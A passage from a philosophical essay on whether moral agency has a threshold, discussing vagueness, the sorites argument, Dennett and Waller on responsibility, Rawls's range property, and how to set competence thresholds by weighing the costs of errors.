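Even a property that looks simple can be ranked in competing ways. Katz and Sandroni borrow an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which each of a thousand people lives at either a very high level or a low one. As the number at the low level rises from 1 to 999, we could say that inequality gets steadily worse, because more people have a complaint, or steadily better, because singling out one person is especially objectionable. It might also get worse and then better, because the population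 is least uniform in the middle, or stay the same, because all these societies tolerate the same kind of injustice. Similarly, if one child loses her temper rarely but violently, and another loses his often but mildly, it isn't obvious which has less self-control.

The argument is also a problem for Coates and Swenson's measure of reactivity, which depends on how much would have to change before someone acted differently. Katz and Sandroni point out that there are several ways to measure how far a guilty killing is from innocence. We could ask how much would have to change for it to have been involuntary, or self-defence, or a pure accident, and each question may rank the same killers differently.

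Katz and Sandroni explain well why nobody can say that a case is sixty per cent self-defence. They are less convincing when they suggest that this is why courts should choose between two verdicts. A court with two verdicts still has to decide each in-between case, and if it cannot order those cases, it cannot ensure that everyone it convicts was further from self-defence than everyone it acquits. Courts also routinely grade things. As Endicott notes, judges have to ask how serious an assault was, or how much a former spouse needs, and these questions have no precise answers. The lack of order among in-between cases is a reason to distrust precise percentages, but it does not favour two verdicts over three or four.

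### Partial rankings and separate tasks

Gradualists can reply that they never needed a complete ranking. They can rank one person above another only if she is at least as good on every relevant ability and better on at least one, and leave all other pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses such partial orders as an alternative to the single list that benchmarks for optimisation methods are usually meant to produce. On this rule, a typical adult ranks above a typical four-year-old, but Ada, Ben and Cora are unranked relative to one another, so the cycle disappears.

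This ordering is enough to support the scalar claim, because it gives "more of an agent" a clear meaning for many pairs. Making blame exactly proportional to agency would also require a number for each person's degree of agency.

Gradualists can add that we rarely need to know how much of an agent someone is in general. Looking after a cat takes memory and self-control, while deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth takes more moral understanding. We might sensibly choose Ben to look after the cat and ask Ada for advice about the friend. Once we know the task, we know which abilities to consider and roughly how much each matters.

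The problem does not go away entirely, because a single task can call for several abilities, and a single legal standard can involve several quantities. Suppose negligence means taking a risk whose expected harm is greater than its expected benefit. Katz and Sandroni observe that we could rank careless acts by their expected harm, or by how far that harm exceeds the expected benefit. But the purpose of the standard at least gives us a basis for arguing for one ranking over the other, which we lack when we ask who is more of an agent overall.

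This reply also helps people who believe in a natural boundary, because a boundary doesn't require a complete order any more than gradualism does. A driving examiner can set minimum standards for eyesight and knowledge of the rules, and pass everybody who meets both, without deciding whether a sharp-eyed candidate is better than a knowledgeable one. Agency might likewise require a minimum of each of several abilities. The ranking problem therefore refutes only the view that agency is a single scale with a boundary somewhere along it. Someone who gives up that view can still believe in natural minimums, but has to find a break in each ability or a point at which the abilities begin to work together.

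### The sorites argument

Different children may not form an order, but the days of one child's life do. This is all we need for a sorites argument, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. In the traditional version, which Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, describes, a million suitably arranged grains make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, then taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, and it follows absurdly that one grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, one condition for such an argument is that we can construct a suitable series. Endicott points out that change over time supplies one even for a word as vague as "nice". For moral agency, the argument is:

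1. A newborn baby is not a moral agent.
2. If someone is not a moral agent on one day of her life, she is not a moral agent on the next day either.
3. Therefore, nobody ever becomes a moral agent.

If we apply the second premise about eleven thousand times, we get from a newborn baby to a woman of thirty. We can also argue in the other direction. The woman is a moral agent and being a day younger never makes the difference, so she was a moral agent on the day she was born.

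Gradualists should be careful about denying that there is a boundary on the grounds of the second premise, that no single day could turn a non-agent into an agent. If that were true, either nobody would be an agent or babies would be agents too. The argument is valid by ordinary standards and its conclusion is false, so the second premise cannot be true as it stands. But in classical logic, if the premise is false, then somebody is not a moral agent one day and is one the next. We have to accept this surprising result, revise the logic, or find some other way to resist the argument.

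### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists accept the result. They think words have sharp boundaries, and that vagueness is only our ignorance of where those boundaries are. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1995) contrasts this with the more common belief that there is a real region of borderline cases between, for example, people who are bald and people who aren't.

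The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who developed the best-known version, also offers an explanation for why we cannot find the boundaries. According to his *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, a very slight difference in how people use a word can slightly change its meaning, and speakers cannot detect such differences. Williamson also thinks that knowledge requires safety from error, so a true belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have been wrong. Suppose that "moral agent" begins to apply to Cora on her 2,500th day, when she is nearly seven. Her teacher says on that day that Cora is a moral agent, and he is right. But if people had used the phrase very slightly more strictly, his sentence would have been false and he would have said it anyway, so he was right by luck and didn't know that she was a moral agent.

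In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) grant for most of the paper that vague words have exact cut-off points, but argue that Williamson has not explained why we cannot know them.

Endicott doubts that the boundaries exist. Williamson imagines speakers who know everything relevant about a word and go through a series of cases one at a time, with instructions to apply the word in as few cases as its meaning permits. He argues that they would all stop at the same point, which would mark a boundary. Endicott replies that they must all stop together only if there is already a sharp line between the uses that the meaning permits and those it doesn't, and whether there is such a line is what's in dispute. This seems right, but it only removes an argument for epistemicism and doesn't affect the view's main attraction, which is that it lets us keep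 classical logic.

In any case, epistemicism is less of a threat to gradualism than it looks. If agency begins on Cora's 2,500th day and not on her 2,501st, this is partly because of how people use the phrase "moral agent". If people had used it a little differently, the boundary would have been somewhere else, although Cora would have been exactly the same. Such a boundary is sharp, but it isn't natural in the way that the freezing point of water is. Williamson's view contradicts gradualists who say that there is no boundary, but not those who say that nothing in children themselves distinguishes one day from the days around it.

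### Does it matter for policy?

The main alternative is that the boundary is vague. If so, there is a range of days on which it is indeterminate whether Cora is a moral agent, and knowing everything about her would not settle the matter. Some philosophers say the sentence "Cora is a moral agent" is neither true nor false on those days, and others say it is true to some degree.

Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* discusses an argument by the philosopher Scott Soames that the choice between these views makes a practical difference. Two towns ban vehicles from their parks, one to reduce pollution and the other to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Someone arrives on a skateboard, which is a borderline vehicle. If it is indeterminate whether a skateboard is a vehicle, officials can consult the purpose of the ban, allowing the skateboard in the first town and forbidding it in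 the second. But if "vehicle" has a hidden boundary, Soames argues, officials should treat the skateboard as whatever it most probably is, which would give the same answer in both towns regardless of each ban's purpose.

Silk replies that the rule-makers' purposes may help determine what "vehicle" means in the rule. An epistemicist official could then treat those purposes as evidence of where the hidden boundary lies, and reach different decisions in the two towns. Silk concludes that less depends on the theory of vagueness than Soames thinks.

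A similar conclusion seems right for moral agency. Suppose a school makes pupils pay for damage if they are mature enough to be responsible for it, and the head teacher has to decide about a borderline pupil. If there is a hidden boundary, she could get the answer wrong, so she should consider whether it would be worse to charge a pupil who is not responsible or to excuse one who is. If the boundary is vague, there may be no right answer, so she should consider what the rule is for. Both approaches will often lead her to the same decision, because how bad each mistake would be depends largely on the rule's purpose. More research on child development would not find a hidden boundary, since on Williamson's view we would miss it even if we knew everything about the pupil.

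The two views still differ over what the pupil can complain about. If there is a hidden boundary, the head may have misclassified him, though nobody will ever be able to show it. If his case is truly indeterminate, she has not misclassified him, and he can complain only that her decision was unfair or unwise. A legislature that wants to set a fixed age cannot derive one from either view.

### Vague thresholds and arbitrary ones

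Philosophers who make moral status depend on having enough of some ability often say that the threshold is vague but that the vagueness is harmless. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer argue in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) that this answer is not good enough. Their paper is about moral status, not moral agency, so we have to check which of their arguments also apply to agency.

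A threshold is vague if it is indeterminate whether some levels suffice. A parent who says "you can play outside until it gets dark" sets a vague threshold, but there is a good reason for it. "Until 8.10" is precise, but it is arbitrary if nothing favours 8.10 over 8.15. Floris and Timmer think that if a threshold for moral status is merely vague, we can keep the theory behind it and treat borderline beings with caution, but if the threshold is arbitrary, the theory has to change.

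Floris and Timmer argue that a vague range doesn't remove arbitrariness, because the range has edges. Suppose that moral status requires a certain ability, and that it is indeterminate whether levels 4 to 6 are enough. A being just below level 4 then definitely lacks the status, while the status of a being at level 4 is indeterminate, and we have no good reason to treat them differently. If the range had no edges, they say, it would spread over the whole scale.

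This conclusion is premature. People who think a word is vague usually think "borderline case" is vague too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. On that view, there is no exact level at which borderline cases begin. It doesn't follow that every case is borderline. That inference uses the same kind of step-by-step reasoning as the sorites argument.

Floris and Timmer have a better argument about what is at stake. Not knowing exactly when it gets dark does little harm, but it is much worse if a being's protection against serious harm depends on a decision for which there is no sufficient reason. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, similarly objects that a mental threshold attaches a major difference in moral status to an insignificant difference between beings. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has suggested giving an intermediate status to those near the line, but Ebert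 argues that this doesn't solve the problem. At the least, it seems to leave two lines to justify.

### Why freezing is different

Someone might object that many all-or-nothing properties depend on ones that come in degrees. Whether water is frozen depends on its temperature, and whether a student passes an exam depends on their marks. Moral status might likewise consist in falling within a certain range, which would make it what the philosopher John Rawls called a range property.

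Floris and Timmer reply that in these examples something explains where the change comes. Natural laws explain why water freezes at a certain temperature, and the rules of the exam explain why a candidate with a certain mark passes. They think moral status has no such explanation, because no law of nature connects a level of mental ability with a moral claim on others. They also reject an appeal to social convention, because conventions depend on arbitrary decisions and could support prejudice against disabled people, people of a certain age, or other species.

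The philosopher Shelly Kagan tries to avoid the problem by saying that any degree of autonomy, however low, gives a being some standing, and that more autonomy gives it stronger rights. But autonomy depends on other abilities, such as remembering information and choosing between preferences. Floris and Timmer object that nobody has a principled account of how much of these abilities a being needs to have any autonomy at all.

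Floris and Timmer also consider the idea that certain combinations of abilities "click" and produce something new. A defender of this idea would have to explain why only those combinations click. They think such an explanation is more likely for something basic, such as consciousness, than for autonomy or rational agency.

### Making less depend on the line

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds, but that less should depend on these thresholds because they are arbitrary. On their moderate discontinuity view, crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference to a being's status. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, this must be mainly because of how far they are from the threshold.

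Suppose the threshold is at level 5 of some ability, and compare a being at level 4 with one at level 6. On a view that makes the threshold very important, their degrees of moral status might be 4 and 10. On the moderate view, the second being's interests might count twice as much as the first's, but not vastly more. The difference between a being far below the threshold and one far above it can be much larger.

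Suppose that a dolphin is just below the threshold for personhood and a three-year-old child is just above it. The child's interests then cannot count for much more than the dolphin's. If all persons have equal moral status, an adult's interests cannot either. Floris and Timmer conclude that we cannot believe both that persons are one another's equals and that their status is far higher than that of all other animals.

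One way to resist the objection to thresholds is to argue that small differences can have large moral effects. *Continuity in Morality and Law* (Segev 2021) describes the common view that right and wrong actions differ importantly, even when the facts that make one right and the other wrong differ very slightly. If that is correct, a large moral difference that rests on a small factual one needn't be suspicious. Segev rejects the common view, and thinks the moral standing of actions is more a matter of degree. But Floris and Timmer have a reply that works even if the common view is correct. When an action is only just wrong, some fact makes it wrong, such as the availability of a slightly better alternative, whereas their objection to thresholds is that nothing favours one exact level over the next.

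### From moral status to moral agency

The complaint about exact levels also applies to agency, since we know of no law of nature that determines how much self-control makes someone accountable. But the idea of a click looks more promising here than Floris and Timmer suggest. In the first of Nailer's two steps, children begin to have desires about other people's mental states. This would explain why it makes sense to blame them for ill will only from then on. Floris and Timmer ask for this kind of explanation, but the evidence for the step is contested, and the step may itself be gradual.

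Kagan's approach also works better for agency than for moral status. Applied to moral status, it implies that some people matter more than others because they are more autonomous, which few of us would accept. We could avoid this by giving equal status to every being with any autonomy, but that would include a creature imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which makes a simple decision, such as to have lunch now, about once a decade. Degrees of agency don't raise this difficulty, because we already expect more of adults than of twelve-year-olds without thinking that adults matter more. We can call Arneson's creature an agent to a minute degree and expect almost nothing of it. So we may not need a threshold in our informal moral dealings with one another.

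The two subjects differ most in the role convention plays. A baby's claim not to be hurt does not depend on what anyone has agreed, so Floris and Timmer are right that convention cannot decide whether the baby has it. But some statuses that go with agency, such as being licensed to drive or able to make a legally binding contract, exist only because people made rules for them. The people who make those rules can also decide where the status begins, much as an exam board sets a pass mark.

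A convention can settle who may sign a contract, but it cannot give anyone the abilities that make blame fair. If a parliament made five-year-olds fully liable for theft, the courts could convict them, but the children would not deserve blame as adults do. Conventions may still affect what we can fairly blame people for. If everyone in a village knows that twelve-year-olds there are expected to look after younger children, a twelve-year-old who wanders off has less excuse than she would have elsewhere.

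The proposal to make less depend on where the line falls suits responses that come in degrees, such as blame, damages and prison sentences. Suppose a country exempted everyone under twelve from punishment and sentenced everyone else as an adult. If two boys committed the same burglary, one the day before his twelfth birthday and the other on it, the first would go unpunished and the second would receive a full adult sentence. A moderate rule would give the second boy a light penalty and increase penalties gradually with age.

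The proposal is harder to apply to abilities because it depends on distance from the threshold. Floris and Timmer illustrate it with a single property on a single scale. If agency depends on several abilities, Ada may be far above the minimum for grasp of reasons and slightly below the minimum for self-control, so no single distance separates her from the threshold. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber raises a related difficulty about jurors, who have to decide how much recklessness is extreme without a shared way of representing amounts of it. Age avoids this problem because everyone can count it in months, but it doesn't measure ability.

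We cannot always reduce the difference in treatment on either side of a threshold. A court can reduce a sentence by a third, but an election official must either give someone a ballot paper or refuse. A girl who is a day too young cannot vote at all, so we cannot defend the age limit by saying that little depends on it. We would have to explain why a fixed age is better than judging each would-be voter individually.

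## Can a conventional line be fair?

Any fixed voting or driving age excludes some people who are more capable than some of those it admits. One defence is that the line is a rule of a practice people have made, and that such a rule can be fair even if nothing in nature changes at that point. In *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), on a book by the philosopher Bruce Waller, Daniel Dennett defends the line between people who are responsible and people who aren't in the same way.

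Waller thinks people have a kind of free will that fits a scientific view of the world, but that nobody is morally responsible. He means that nobody truly deserves praise, blame, reward or punishment, however useful they may be. Dennett agrees that this absolute kind of responsibility, which he calls guilt in the eyes of God, does not exist. But he thinks another kind does, and that we would be much worse off without it.

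### Home runs and driving licences

In baseball, a ball that flies 350 feet and clears the fence is a home run, while one that drops two feet short is only a fly ball. The two hits are almost the same physical feat. Yet nobody suggests that umpires should drop this arbitrary distinction and judge each hit by all its natural properties. Home runs are real, but they exist only because people devised the rules of baseball, and the game needs sharp lines like this one.

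Dennett thinks that whether someone is morally responsible is a fact of the same kind. Responsibility belongs to a large system of institutions that includes promises and contracts. Suppose you sign a contract with a penalty clause, fail to deliver and refuse to pay. If lawsuits don't work, the state may eventually take the money by force or put you on trial. He holds that you tacitly agreed to this when you signed, and that it is a wonderful bargain because nobody could rely on a contract otherwise.

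His favourite example of a fair line is the rule, common in the United States, that nobody under sixteen may drive. He thinks the rule is fair, although he calls it arbitrary and says it ignores small differences in applicants' ability and maturity by design.

Waller's name for this defence of responsibility is the plateau argument, as Lemos (2017) explains in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*. It runs roughly as follows:

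1. Nature provides no well-defined boundary between people who are responsible and people who aren't.
2. A practice of holding people responsible needs such a boundary, as baseball needs a fence.
3. People therefore set a level of competence that most adults reach, and treat everyone above it as responsible without examining the differences between them.
4. This is fair, because the participants accept the practice, can revise it and benefit from it.

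Dennett grants that people reach the plateau partly by luck and are not responsible for having got there, but he holds them responsible for what they do once they are there.

Baseball is a better comparison for driving licences than for blame. The law determines who holds a licence, just as the rules of baseball determine what a home run is, but no rule can give people the abilities that make blame fair. Dennett's argument therefore needs the fourth step to show that the line is fair to the people it affects, not just that people have drawn one.

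### Acceptance, revision and benefit

Dennett says the home run rule is fair because its likely participants negotiated it. Waller objects that agreement doesn't make a game fair, since you might agree to play tennis in ten-pound combat boots against an opponent in tennis shoes. Dennett replies that one player's agreement may prove little, but a game that almost everybody agrees to play is probably about as fair as anyone could make it.

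That inference works only if people can reasonably refuse. Dennett points out that anyone who dislikes the practice of responsibility can live as a hermit, fishing and foraging on a deserted island. In Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), Waller replies that someone who dislikes football can take up backgammon, but nobody can pick a different society, and the people who remain would regard anyone who opted out as demented. Lemos agrees, and calls the practice an offer one can't refuse. This objection seems right, because if people would accept almost any society rather than live alone, their acceptance shows only that the society is better than living alone.

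The driving age raises a further difficulty because the legislators who set it are already past it, and the fifteen-year-olds who bear the burden have no vote. Baseball players, by contrast, have to play by the rules they negotiate. The driving age is tolerable because everyone takes a turn bearing the burden. A girl of fifteen has to wait a year, as older drivers once did, and will then have the same freedom.

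This answer does not work for every line. A court may judge that a woman with a severe intellectual disability cannot manage her own money. She had no say in the standard and will probably never meet it, so other people's acceptance of it does not make it fair to her. The rule has to be justified by her own interests, for instance because it protects her savings from people who would cheat her.

Dennett also thinks that rules are almost guaranteed to be fair because people keep reconsidering them. His own view that American criminal justice is "obscenely mis-instituted" counts against this, since voters and legislatures have been able to revise it for over two centuries.

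Waller suggests that revision might stall because people are uncomfortable benefiting from a system that is not quite fair to others. On this account, they relieve the discomfort by deciding that those who do badly deserve it, and so they stop asking why those people do badly. This is plausible, but Waller offers no direct evidence for it. In a Tufts Now interview, *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), the philosopher Gregg Caruso mentions studies that link belief in free will with belief that good things happen to good people and bad things to bad people. Those studies fit Waller's suggestion, but a link between two beliefs doesn't show that either produces the other.

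The remaining argument for the line's fairness is shared benefit. Dennett argues that nobody has described a workable society without blame and punishment. Waller had cited air traffic control and medicine, where people report their mistakes more honestly if they don't expect blame. Dennett replies that such schemes work only because a threat of punishment remains in the background. A doctor who knew that nothing could happen to him might do whatever he pleased, and might fake the evidence at any hearing into his competence. Waller admits that he has no full alternative and that the schemes he likes still depend on possible punishment.

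Dennett has a good case against abolishing sanctions. It is a weaker case for any particular line, because a society could keep sanctions and still move the line or make less depend on it. Waller says Dennett has really defended a system that is "fair enough", which seems accurate.

The argument depends mainly on shared benefit. Acceptance and openness to revision are better seen as imperfect signs that the benefit is shared. A minimum driving age can be fair to a fifteen-year-old girl who already drives well if, over her whole life, she does better under it than under any practical alternative. Whether she does depends on facts about crashes and the alternatives, and we can't learn those facts from the comparison with baseball.

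### Taking charge and deserving blame

Waller accepts part of the plateau argument. He thinks most adults are competent enough for what he calls take-charge responsibility, which means making their own decisions and running their own lives. People benefit from exercising it, and small differences in talent don't justify taking it away. But he denies that this competence makes anyone deserve blame.

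Lemos retells the example Waller uses to show this. Ann and Barbara have each promised to help a friend move house, and each would rather spend the weekend at the beach. Both are well above the line for competence. Ann thinks about it briefly and goes to the beach. Barbara thinks for longer, remembers some relevant facts and keeps her promise. If Ann had thought for longer, she would have remembered the same facts and kept her promise too.

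Waller says that something must explain why Ann stopped when she did, and that she could not have chosen better given her character and situation. He concludes that it is unfair to blame her, but not that she is incompetent or that anyone else should make her decisions. The choice was her own, though it was a bad one. On the plateau view, by contrast, we don't need to ask why the two women differed, because both meet the threshold for responsibility.

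Dennett replies that he never meant to derive desert in Waller's sense from competence. He proposes take-charge responsibility as a replacement for that kind of desert. Within the practice of holding people responsible, they can still deserve things, as a footballer who commits a bad foul deserves a red card. The referee looks back at what the player did and doesn't ask whether sending him off will do any good. But football has red cards because they make the game possible. Caruso fairly describes this as a forward-looking justification of backward-looking desert.

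Waller and Dennett might now seem to disagree only about the word "deserve". Waller says that nobody deserves punishment and Dennett says that people do, but they mean different things by the word. They also agree on a lot in practice. Dennett wants much shorter sentences and far less imprisonment, and Waller would welcome both.

Still, the word may matter. Tom Clark, who hosted their exchange, thinks talk of just deserts suggests that an offender's suffering is good in itself, which Dennett doesn't believe. Clark seems right. If a penalty is justified only because the practice needs it, any harsher penalty is unjustified, and saying that the offender deserves it can hide this.

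Dennett has a better argument for keeping penalties that look back at the offence, which he credits partly to the philosopher Stephen White. Suppose we detain a mugger only to protect the public and reform him. He will say he has learned his lesson, but it is as hard to know whether he can behave differently now as whether he could have before, so he might wait years for release. Under a fixed sentence, he gets his rights back when the sentence ends. Dennett thinks few people would swap this for indefinite treatment, and he is probably right. But a legislature could cap detention according to the seriousness of the offence without holding that offenders deserve to suffer.

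### Does luck average out?

Caruso rejects desert for a more general reason in *Just Deserts* (Dennett and Caruso, 2021), a debate with Dennett. He distinguishes constitutive luck, which makes you the person you are, from present luck, which affects you around the time you act. He says he might have been born in a country at war and, at thirteen, had to choose between joining one armed group, joining its enemy, and seeing his family massacred for refusing. He thinks most people would be capable of murder in that position. If he is right, those of us who have never killed anyone can't take much credit for it.

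Dennett answers that people can learn to manage their luck. Someone with poor eyesight can get glasses, and a sensible driver stays at home when black ice is forecast. Caruso replies that the ability to notice and deal with such problems is itself a result of luck, and that we can't "undo luck with more luck". Dennett agrees, but says work and skill can undo it. Someone without the character for hard work may still have a determined coach. But Dennett himself says that having such a coach is also lucky, so this doesn't answer Caruso.

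A more promising reply is that luck in acquiring an ability doesn't make every use of it a matter of luck. A chess player may be lucky in her talent and her teachers and still beat her opponent by skill. Caruso could accept this and still deny that she deserves anything for winning, in the sense he and Waller mean. Facts about luck don't seem able to settle that dispute. They are more relevant to whether the practice spreads its burdens fairly, which matters even if Dennett's replacement for desert is right.

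Dennett has long claimed that luck largely averages out. He compares life to a marathon, where a small head start makes hardly any difference. Waller thinks this is absurd, because a good start tends to lead to further advantages and a bad one to further setbacks. Clark adds that life, unlike a sports league, never resets everyone to zero for a new season.

In reply, Dennett asks us to imagine a population of 300 million in which early luck, good or bad, builds on itself in only 3 million lives. Among the other 99 per cent, deprived childhoods turn out well as often as not. He invented these figures only to argue that his claim could be true. He then describes how a society might make it true. Parents who know that others will hold their children responsible take more trouble over the children's moral education, and teachers step in if a child is growing up wild. The Boy Scouts and television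 soap operas may also help.

This is very little evidence for such a large claim. Dennett doesn't estimate how much effect any of these influences has, and some could make things worse. Parents with time and money are probably best able to respond to the incentive he describes, which would help children who were already lucky. And even on his invented figures, bad luck could have got worse for a great many people, who aren't helped by luck averaging out for others.

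Caruso says that prisons are full of people who have endured lifetimes of trauma, poverty and social disadvantage, and that crime has more to do with places and circumstances than with individual character. If he is right, this is strong evidence that luck has not averaged out for prisoners, but it does not show that none of them was responsible. To judge that, we would at least want to know how many people with similar histories never commit a serious crime, and what made the difference.

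Dennett agrees that many prisoners never had a chance to develop maturity and self-control, though he says this isn't true of every prisoner. He wants the system to make much larger "due allowances" for differences in luck and skill than it does now. This is humane, but it is hard to reconcile with a plateau on which we don't look into such differences.

### Regimes of autonomy

If people set the level of competence for their own purposes, we need some way to compare one arrangement with another. Joel Anderson's *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014) starts from the same comparison with driving. Anderson argues that being autonomous, like being able to drive a car, is a status people claim, dispute and attribute to one another. Arguments about the criteria for autonomy are therefore better understood as arguments about packages of thresholds, entitlements, regulations, values and institutions, and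 they should not be attempts to discover what autonomy really is. Anderson calls such a package a regime of autonomy.

Edith, for example, is eighty-two and rather forgetful, and wants to keep managing her pension. Under one regime, she counts as autonomous as long as she understands roughly what she is doing, and she then bears the cost of any bills she forgets. Under another, she also counts as autonomous, but this entitles her to a social worker who reminds her about the bills. Under a third, her autonomy might depend on whether she spends her money in ways that are good for her. These correspond loosely to the neoliberal, solidaristic and perfectionist regimes that Anderson distinguishes. They differ in what a person needs to count as autonomous and in what she gets if she does.

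We can't judge a threshold without considering what happens to the people who fall below it. A strict eyesight test for older drivers is much harsher in a village without buses than in a city with a good underground. The village might do better to pay for a bus than to lower the standard.

According to Anderson, defending a view of autonomy means arguing for the merits of a whole regime in its context and in relation to our other ethical and political commitments. One might object that this leaves no way for a regime to be wrong. If neoliberals judge their regime by neoliberal commitments, and everyone else does likewise, every regime may be justified by its own standards.

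The comparison with driving partly answers the question. "Able to drive" can mean having a licence or being able to control a car. An office could license a man who can't see the road, but the licence wouldn't enable him to control a car. A regime can therefore rest on a mistake about what people are able to do, and so fail by its own standards. Its rules can also fit together badly. If the law held Edith liable for her debts on the ground that she understands money, but refused to let her spend any on the ground that she doesn't, the combination would be very hard to justify.

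Roberts (2018) starts instead from competence, which is less contested than autonomy. On this account, people have a right to make a decision without interference if they exercise certain abilities well enough, and the level required depends on how risky the decision is. This would give Edith a standard to appeal to against a regime that interfered too much. But regimes can also differ on which risks people should be free to take, so the standard isn't entirely independent of the dispute.

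Some regimes are accurate about people's abilities, internally consistent and still terrible. Rawls (1999) observes in *A Theory of Justice* that slave and caste systems may satisfy a procedural kind of equality, which requires only treating similar cases similarly. To condemn a caste system, we need a commitment that its defenders may not share, such as the principle that a line must be justifiable to the people it excludes. Anderson's approach leaves room for such a principle but does not establish it. To show that a regime is wrong, we have to argue about ethics as well as about how well it works.

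### Points inside a circle

So far the main question has been whether a line is fair to people below it. Ann and Barbara raise the question of why differences between people above the line shouldn't count.

Rawls faced this question in explaining why people are entitled to equal justice. He argues that they are entitled to it because they are moral persons, meaning that they can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, which is a desire to apply fair principles and act on them. Both abilities vary from person to person, but Rawls thinks that anyone who has them to a minimum degree is owed the full protection of justice. He sets the minimum low enough for almost everybody to meet, and counts infants because they have the potential to develop these abilities. He therefore bases moral status, which concerns what people are owed, on abilities that belong to moral agency.

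Rawls considers being a moral person a range property, and he explains the idea with a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, a point at the centre and a point 0.99 from it are equally inside. Similarly, two people can be equally moral persons even if one has a much more developed sense of justice. Rawls treats any ability above the minimum as a natural asset, like a talent for music. Someone who is unusually impartial may make a good judge and enjoy the benefits of that office, but doesn't get more liberty than anyone else.

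The circle also illustrates the critics' objection. A third point, 1.01 from the centre, is outside. If it lies in the same direction as the second point, the two are only 0.02 apart, while the second point is 0.99 from the centre. If such a small difference matters at the edge, it is odd that a difference almost fifty times as large doesn't matter inside. One critic, Thomas Christiano, argues that if we value an ability enough to base people's status on it, we should value having more of it even more. People's status would then be proportional to their ability instead of equal.

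Rawls suspects this objection seems compelling because people assume morality is about maximising something. If the aim were to produce as much satisfaction as possible, it could make sense to give more rights to people who would produce or enjoy more of it. His theory has no such aim, so he doesn't have to count the differences, but this doesn't give a positive reason for ignoring them.

Andersson (2022), in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, tries to give a fair basis for such a line. Rawls's principles are meant to set fair terms for people who cooperate in producing what a society has to share. To take part, people have to be able to understand and follow common rules. This minimum matters because cooperation requires it, not because the ability is precious, so it doesn't follow that people with more of the ability have a higher status.

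Driving is a good parallel. The licence exists so that people can share the roads safely, and everyone who can do that gets the same one. A rally driver has no more right of way at a junction than someone who has only just passed the test, even though both needed driving skill to get the licence.

Andersson recognises that this reasoning shows why there is a minimum but doesn't prove that everyone above it is equal, since being a better participant might still matter. He therefore adds an argument from luck. People don't deserve their genes or their upbringing, so it seems wrong for these to give some people a greater say in the rules that govern everyone. Luck also affects who reaches the minimum, but the earlier reasoning explains why ability matters there, and that explanation doesn't cover differences above the minimum.

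Andersson limits this defence to the sharing of what cooperation produces. People who can't take part may have other claims of justice, including claims to compensation for their bad luck. The defence therefore gives no general reason to ignore differences above a line. Whether to ignore them depends on what the line is for. Insurers, for example, charge some licensed drivers more than others, and the reasons for giving them all the same licence don't count against this.

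Andersson's use of luck also helps explain what is troubling about the plateau argument. He uses luck to defend equal treatment above the line, while Waller and Caruso use it to attack equal treatment there. Both views can be right, because equal rights are a benefit, and whichever of Ann and Barbara was less lucky in her abilities loses nothing by sharing them. Blame is a burden, and it is harder on the unlucky if we blame people equally for the same failing, however poor their abilities.

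A plateau is therefore easier to defend for standing than for blame. Everyone above the line can have the same right to make promises and to answer for breaking them, while the amount of blame still depends on how hard the promise was to keep. Dennett could then keep his line and still make the allowances he wants.

### Respect and looking no further

Ian Carter offers another reason to ignore differences above the line in the 2011 article *Respect and the Basis of Equality*. Carter agrees with the critics that Rawls gave no independent reason for choosing his range property, and finds one in the idea of respect. Carter argues that to respect people as agents, we must treat them as opaque. Once it is clear that they meet the minimum, respect requires us to respond to them as the agents they outwardly appear to be, without looking inside to assess how good their abilities are.

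On this view the differences are real and might be important, but it is not our place to measure them. If an official graded citizens on their judgement and gave those with higher grades more freedom to decide where to live, most of us would find this insulting even if the grades were accurate, and Carter's account explains why.

An obvious difficulty is that somebody has to examine people's capacities to find out who qualifies. Carter can reply that this respect is owed only to those who meet the minimum, and that a rough check is less intrusive than a full assessment. But people close to the line, including some who turn out to be above it, will face much more scrutiny than others.

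The demand for opacity also depends on the relationship. A doctor or a driving examiner has to assess people's abilities and doesn't insult them by doing so. Carter's argument is most convincing about how a state assigns its citizens' basic rights. It is less convincing about blame, because people often want others to consider what they were able to do. Marcia, who missed the airport run because she was depressed, would hardly feel respected if her friend refused on principle to take that into account. Opacity seems to be a protection that people can give up when it would harm them.

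Respect gives us one reason to prefer a fixed voting age to judging each would-be voter individually. An official who checks a birth certificate doesn't have to assess anyone's judgement. A seventeen-year-old may be annoyed that she can't vote, but nobody has examined her and found her too foolish.

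## Where should a threshold be placed?

We have to know what a threshold is for before we can put it in the right place. Kolber imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and asks where the tall ones begin. If "tall" means able to reach a particular shelf, we can find the line by measuring. If it means tall enough for professional basketball, the line belongs much further along.

Competence thresholds are usually meant to let capable people do something and to prevent the harm that less capable people would do. These purposes conflict whenever we are unsure who is capable, because a stricter threshold prevents more harm but also excludes more people who are capable.

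### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a woman applies to be a lifeguard at a swimming pool, and the manager thinks the probability that she is competent is *p*. Hiring her if she is incompetent has a cost *A*, because a swimmer might drown. Rejecting her if she is competent has a cost *E*, because she loses a job and the pool loses a good lifeguard. The expected cost of hiring her is then (1 − *p*)*A*, and the expected cost of rejecting her is *pE*. The manager should hire her if rejecting her has the higher expected cost:

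*pE* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently *p* > *A*/(*A* + *E*).

If hiring an incompetent lifeguard is nine times as bad as rejecting a competent one, we can set *A* = 9 and *E* = 1, and the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad when hiring someone to sell tickets at the pool, the threshold for that job is 0.5. An applicant who is 70 per cent likely to be competent at each job should therefore get the ticket job but not the lifeguard job. The manager can make different decisions about the two jobs while being equally confident in her competence at both.

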